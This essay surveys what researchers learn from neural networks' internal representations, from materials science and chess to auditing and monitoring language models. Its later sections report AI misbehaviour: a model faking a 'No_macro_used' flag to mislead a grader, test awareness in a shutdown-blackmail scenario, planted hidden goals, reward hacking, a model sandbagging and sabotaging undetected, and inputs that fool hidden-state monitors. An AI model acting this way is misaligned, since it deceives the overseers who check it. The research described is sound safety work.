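The Jacobian lens is less prone to invention because it uses one fixed table per layer, which can't make up a plausible detail such as the host of an awards ceremony. But its lists of single words are harder to interpret and cover only a small part of each state. Fluent descriptions may also omit information that a model can't put into words, even though they seem more complete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted trigger that it can't name, although other methods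 can detect the trigger in its hidden states. If a description doesn't mention something, that is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't contain it.

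## Learning new science and new chess from networks

Researchers have checked most readings of representations against facts they already had, such as the position of a disc on an Othello board or the latitude of a city. It is harder to show that people can learn something new from a representation. A network can give people a prediction they can use or knowledge they can state. For example, a doctor can use a model's risk score without learning anything about the disease, but a doctor who learns that a certain pattern in the blood goes with the disease can explain it to colleagues, test it on new patients and look for its cause.

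### Ranking materials by their word vectors

A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity. Researchers rate these materials by a figure of merit called zT, and can compute one important part of it, the power factor, from a material's structure. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used word vectors to look for new thermoelectrics. They collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts, kept the 1.5 million on inorganic materials, and trained the skip-gram version of word2vec with 200 numbers per word. The program had no built-in knowledge of chemistry and treated each formula as a word. Even so, the five formulas with vectors closest to that of LiCoO₂, a common cathode material in lithium-ion batteries, were all lithium-ion cathode materials too.

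Formulas and ordinary words share one space, so materials can be ranked by how close they lie to the word "thermoelectric". The researchers ranked 7,663 compounds that no abstract mentioned together with a thermoelectric keyword, using the cosine between each compound's context vector and the word vector for "thermoelectric". Word2vec compresses a table of PMI values, and that table can't rank these compounds because none of them occurs with the word. The vectors make a ranking possible because compression fills the table's empty cells from the pattern of the others. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ is strongly associated with "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", as are many known thermoelectrics.

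Tshitoyan and colleagues first compared the ranking with computed power factors, which were not used in training. The top ten candidates averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The team also compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.59 for the power factor and 0.52 for zT. The computed power factors had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured ones. The laboratory comparison is weaker evidence that the ranking can predict new results, because these materials had already been measured and the abstracts had probably discussed many of them.

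### Would it have worked in the past?

To test whether the vectors could predict later research, the researchers trained separate vectors on 18 sets of abstracts, each ending in a different year between 2001 and 2018. From each set they took the 50 top-ranked unstudied materials and counted how many later appeared in the literature alongside a thermoelectric keyword. Within five years, these materials were on average eight times as likely to do so as a random unstudied material, and three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. Looking for a band gap, which every specialist knows to do, therefore accounts for a good part of the eightfold advantage.

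The top five candidates from abstracts published before 2009 had mixed fates:

| Material | What had happened by 2019 |
|---|---|
| CuGaTe₂ | Reported in 2012, and one of the best thermoelectrics known |
| ReS₂ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric 8–9 years after the prediction |
| CdIn₂Te₄ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric 8–9 years after the prediction |
| HgZnTe | Not studied, and contains toxic mercury |
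| SmInO₃ | Not studied, contains expensive elements, and had fallen in the ranking |

A "hit" in this test means that somebody studied the material as a thermoelectric, not that the material is a good one. Chemists choose what to study partly from the same literature that produced the vectors, so a high hit rate could mean that the vectors predict what chemists will study next. The computed power factors are better evidence that the ranking also reflects how well the materials perform.

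"Unstudied" also meant only that the collected abstracts did not report a study. The researchers searched the literature by hand for the first 150 predictions from the full collection and found that 48 of them (32%) had already appeared as thermoelectrics in other papers. That is a good sign for the ranking but leaves fewer new candidates. Other groups reported a few of the remaining candidates as good thermoelectrics while the paper was in preparation and review.

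Tshitoyan and colleagues did not make or measure any of the candidates themselves. Machine learning has had limited success in producing thermoelectrics that work in the laboratory. In one successful case, Zhong and colleagues trained a model in 2023 on about 600 measured zT values and synthesised several of the materials it predicted would have a high zT. One of them, Cu₀.₄₅Ag₀.₅₅GaTe₂, reached a zT of about 1.90. It is closely related to CuGaTe₂, but the model predicted it from measurements, not word vectors.

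In a Berkeley Lab release, Anubhav Jain said the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". That description seems right. The method predicts new candidates, and a chemist can trace each one to the words that link it to "thermoelectric". But the links are things chemists already knew, such as that many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

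AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's hidden states and human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have.

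AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that the search preferred and a worse one that it had also explored, and recorded the hidden states along both. They then looked for a vector v with

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the hidden state at step t of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the one at step t of the worse one. Among the vectors that satisfy this, the method takes the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few active coordinates.

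Suppose the differences z⁺ − z⁻ at two steps are (2, 1) and (4, −3), and v must have a dot product of at least 1 with each. Without a positive margin, v = 0 would always qualify. Both (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2) qualify, but their coordinates sum to 0.5 and 0.6, so the method selects (0.5, 0), which uses a single coordinate. The researchers also added worse continuations that branch off one or more moves later, so that fewer vectors fit by accident. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

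This procedure yields many vectors, most of them useless or familiar. The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

The teachability filter used a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero chosen to agree with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify a concept. The researchers trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

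The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of hidden states. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A positive score means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, at least as AlphaZero's own network encodes them. People may still have known the idea, because a grandmaster may know a plan that seldom arises in play.

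### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

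| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Every player improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Each player had a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a total of 11 extra puzzles, so the standard error can't be much below 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even at 0.3, the gain would be nearly three standard errors above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

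The bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group for the grandmasters. The student network was compared with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests. After seeing a dozen puzzles whose answers are strange, quiet moves, a strong player may start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty, and call the study a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up.

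In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour leaves Black's pawn one square further forward and Black's king weaker, though it seems to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards, and called the idea in another of its puzzles "not natural".

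It is much harder to say what the concept is, because the method produces no written description. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, but they admit that this may not capture the concept and that it is not clear exactly what the example positions have in common. They also looked for links between the vector and concepts that people had already labelled. They found links to control of space and to recapturing pieces, but these are too general to identify the concept.

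If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without a rule, as a chess student learns from a book of puzzles. Smolensky contrasted this kind of expert intuition with shared knowledge. Here it would have passed from a program to a person without being put into a sentence that someone could check. The result is still remarkable if it holds up, because the researchers used the vector to find the lessons without anyone knowing in advance what they would be about.

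*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* extends the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. The same paper describes a different network that plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Concepts from a chess network could depend just as heavily on familiar positions.

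### Features and annotations in biology

A person can check the label given to a language model's feature by reading the model's input. Goodfire, which works with the Mayo Clinic on models of the genome, notes that these models take in DNA, so neither their inputs nor their hidden states are easy to interpret. Researchers therefore compare features with databases in which biologists have annotated sequences. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, and found features that matched up to 143 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites, compared with up to 15 for single neurons.

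A match with an annotation shows that a feature is readable, but it only confirms what biologists had already recorded. New knowledge would have to come from mismatches. If a binding-site feature activates on a protein with no binding-site annotation, the feature may be wrong or the database may be incomplete, and only an experiment on the protein can show which.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

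A neural network can output candidate disease markers without anyone understanding its hidden states. The Picower Institute at MIT has announced that a model called FINGERS-7B identified new markers for the stage of Alzheimer's disease that precedes memory loss. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) makes a claim that does depend on examining a model's internals.

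The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente's researchers passed such fragments through Pleiades and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors to detect Alzheimer's disease. They used blood from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

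Goodfire's researchers wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the vectors. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors and used derivatives to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine followed fragment length closely. This was a surprise because earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on methylation, although cancer researchers already use fragment length.

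The next step turned the finding into something a person can state. The researchers dropped Pleiades altogether and computed seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate measures. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data and fitted a plain linear classifier to them. On 25 people from a separate study, the results were:

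| Measures used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The hypothesis is that unusually short fragments from certain regions are associated with the disease. Unlike a chess concept, it can be stated in one sentence, and another laboratory can test it without access to Pleiades.

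The evidence that fragment length is a marker of Alzheimer's is weak. With only 25 people, an AUROC of 0.78 could reflect a strong signal or one barely better than guessing, and the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length predicts better than methylation. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned little would also score about 0.5. Goodfire also acknowledges that a confounding factor may explain why fragment length is predictive, and that its methods show what drives the model's predictions, not whether those features reflect the biology of the disease.

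Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained for general use. That claim is premature because Goodfire ran the test itself, though on people from a separate study, and says in its post that validation in larger groups is still under way.

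## Auditing and monitoring models by their representations

Goodfire's researchers examined a model's hidden states to learn about a disease, but developers of language models also examine hidden states to learn about the models themselves. In an audit, usually before release, developers look for flaws that ordinary testing has missed, and they have time to use slow methods and check each finding. A monitor checks every request while people use the model, so it must use little compute and rarely raise false alarms.

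### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. To find the cause before release, Anthropic's researchers ran a natural language autoencoder, which describes hidden states in sentences, on some of these conversations. In one, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions already referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

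Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The language of the reply appeared well before the model began to write in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. Often the prompt had not yet contained any plausible clue to the language, so the researchers suspected that the training data was the cause. If some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, the model would learn to guess a user's native language from faint hints. The researchers later found such examples in the data.

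The false details in such descriptions did little harm here, because the researchers used the descriptions only to decide where to look and relied on the faulty training examples as evidence.

The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers also checked this with an attribution graph, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. The graph supported the finding because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

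### Unstated awareness of being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Developers search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may represent a situation as a test without writing that down. In one run of a simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its hidden states included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

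The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, found something similar in a training task whose instructions forbade macros (short commands that expand into longer code). The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's output contained no such reasoning.

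To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and generated a description for each. A language model then judged whether the description treated the situation as a test, and one such description was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. These are some of the results, including figures from Anthropic's summary:

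| Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Control: Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% |
| Control: real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the written reasoning never mentioned being tested.

The 4% control rate comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat it as the approximate level of noise, and count 10 of 16 evaluations above 5%, seven of them with no written remark about a test. But with only 50 transcripts, the true control rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% may not differ from the control. Small errors also add up, because one description is enough to flag a transcript. If the autoencoder wrongly mentioned a test in one description per thousand,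 about 5% of transcripts would be flagged.

Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model represents. The researchers instead tested whether the measure responded as expected to changes that should raise or lower it. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. Adding a direction for "being tested" to the hidden states raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

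The steering result is the weaker of these, because it shows that the autoencoder can detect the direction when researchers add it, but not how often the direction occurs without steering. The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test it was lower than the rate of written remarks, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare evaluations, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model expects a test 20% of the time.

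### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can check an audit's findings against the truth if they planted the flaw themselves. In one auditing game, the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias favours recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and hide this. The auditor, also a language model, wins if it finds the goal behind the odd behaviour.

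Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded only 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned from the invented documents. When auditors could search the data containing those documents, the search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

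A test on one model with one flaw is weak evidence about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Each was planted in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

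| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

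None of these three tools looks inside the model. Tools that do, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3–4 percentage points. In the easier version of one model, which had planted scepticism about AI regulation, the auditor found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but 15 with forced first words.

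The auditor caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models steered towards honesty reported flaws they didn't have, and the auditor pursued those. A better auditor might get more out of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one flaw may leave unusually clear traces in its hidden states, so flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

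### Probes as monitors

A probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed the hidden states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with a language model that read each request and judged it. The table gives three of their classifiers:

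| Error | Linear probe, average over tokens | Probe with sliding window | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside long texts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
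| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long texts because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a text of 200 tokens the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a text of 900,000 tokens the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless text. The better probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which would be 5 in both cases. But a long text has many windows, and any of them might score high by chance. A variant that took the highest-scoring single tokens missed no long attacks, but flagged 44% of the harmless long texts.

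A probe with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then out of a million requests the probe with the sliding window would catch about 91 of the 100 short attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

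Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest material contained such an attack. On attacks, tasks and instructions all absent from the training data, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of 0.934–0.979, compared with 0.46–0.59 for random directions. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data. Probes trained on little data seemed to rely on shortcuts specific to that data.

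The models often obeyed the hidden instructions anyway. When Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the attacks' success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. A probe on Qwen3-8B worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes. It may therefore be detecting a property of the text that any language model would encode. That is enough for a monitor, but it is not evidence of what a particular agent intends.

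Deception is harder to detect, because the text may contain no sign of it. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes on deceptive replies from Llama 3.3 70B, including some that concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this an insufficient defence. Their caution seems right, since probes trained on other kinds of falsehood failed to detect sycophantic lies in the same model.

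Some researchers now use probes in training as well. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. A later experiment gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that ordinary training taught the models to open the file almost every time and that, according to Goodfire, penalising what the probe detects sharply reduces cheating. Goodfire has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

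Training could teach a model to cheat in ways that the probe misses. People can already find such gaps by searching for inputs that fool monitors of hidden states. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues found inputs that often cut the share of harmful requests caught from 100% to 0% while still getting the model to comply 90% of the time.

### Internal readings in system cards

Written reasoning has been the easiest way to find out why a model acts as it does, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security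 rules less often overall than its predecessor, but concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond written reasoning.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitoring hidden states, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. Its *Path to Astra* describes how it already added classifiers of this kind for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, but detecting a user's misuse is easier than detecting a model's motives.

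Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model, make more use of internal readings. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. For Opus 4.7, it reported that suppressing the model's representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and called this moderately concerning. In the Mythos 5 card, it went further and wrote that its analyses indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions, it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The analyses can show that a representation linked to wrongdoing is active during the action. Calling this awareness is an interpretation, and as with the measurements of test awareness, there is no ground truth to check it against.

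*White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic treated consistent mentions of a concept across many tokens as solid evidence. Repetition makes a claim more likely to be true, but mistakes can also repeat, because neighbouring hidden states are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related objection, that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test and may share its assumptions.

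### Models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, with models they can understand rather than opaque models explained afterwards. She argued that an explanation can't match the model completely, because it would then be the model and nobody would need the original. If a simple explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

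Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin gave three rules that predict arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict arrest for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can check whether the rules apply to a defendant, and can object to their use of age and sex. She reasoned that when many models predict equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

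Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something. For text and images, no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a neural network. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify a decision by comparing parts of a picture with learned examples. Barez and colleagues review ways to make language models easier to understand by design, such as training them with most weights set to zero. Such language models remain far less capable than ordinary ones that use the same amount of computation.

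Other critics doubt that understanding is the right requirement. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long prescribed drugs, such as aspirin, without knowing how they worked, because trials had shown that they were effective. On this view, a model needs careful testing more than an explanation. This argument is good where researchers can measure outcomes on cases like those the model will face, but it is weaker for a language model that may recognise a test. An experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that showing people the workings of a simple model helped them predict its output but made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had more information to process.

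Rudin's objection applies fully to verbalizers, since a verbalizer is one neural network explaining another, and most of its claims about the text may be false. Editing the hidden state is a partial answer she didn't discuss. It tests an explanation on the original model, but it can't make the explanation complete.

### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements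 of the decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides one.

If a bank uses a model's score to refuse a loan, Article 86 of the EU AI Act is about how much the score counted, whether an employee could overrule it, and which facts about the applicant mattered most. The Act does not require anyone to explain the model's hidden states. Telling the applicant only that a feature labelled "unstable income" was active would probably not be enough, because the applicant still wouldn't know whether that feature affected the score, whether the label was right in this case, or what the bank did with the score.

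In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving someone a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation under the EU's data protection law. It suggested instead telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

One can give such an answer by changing the applicant's income in the input and running the system again, without looking at any hidden state. A feature label might help explain a refusal when the input gives no obvious reason for it. The bank would then need to show that changing the feature changes the score, and to translate the label into facts that the applicant can dispute. A bank that buys its scores from another company usually can't access the hidden states, so it could do neither.
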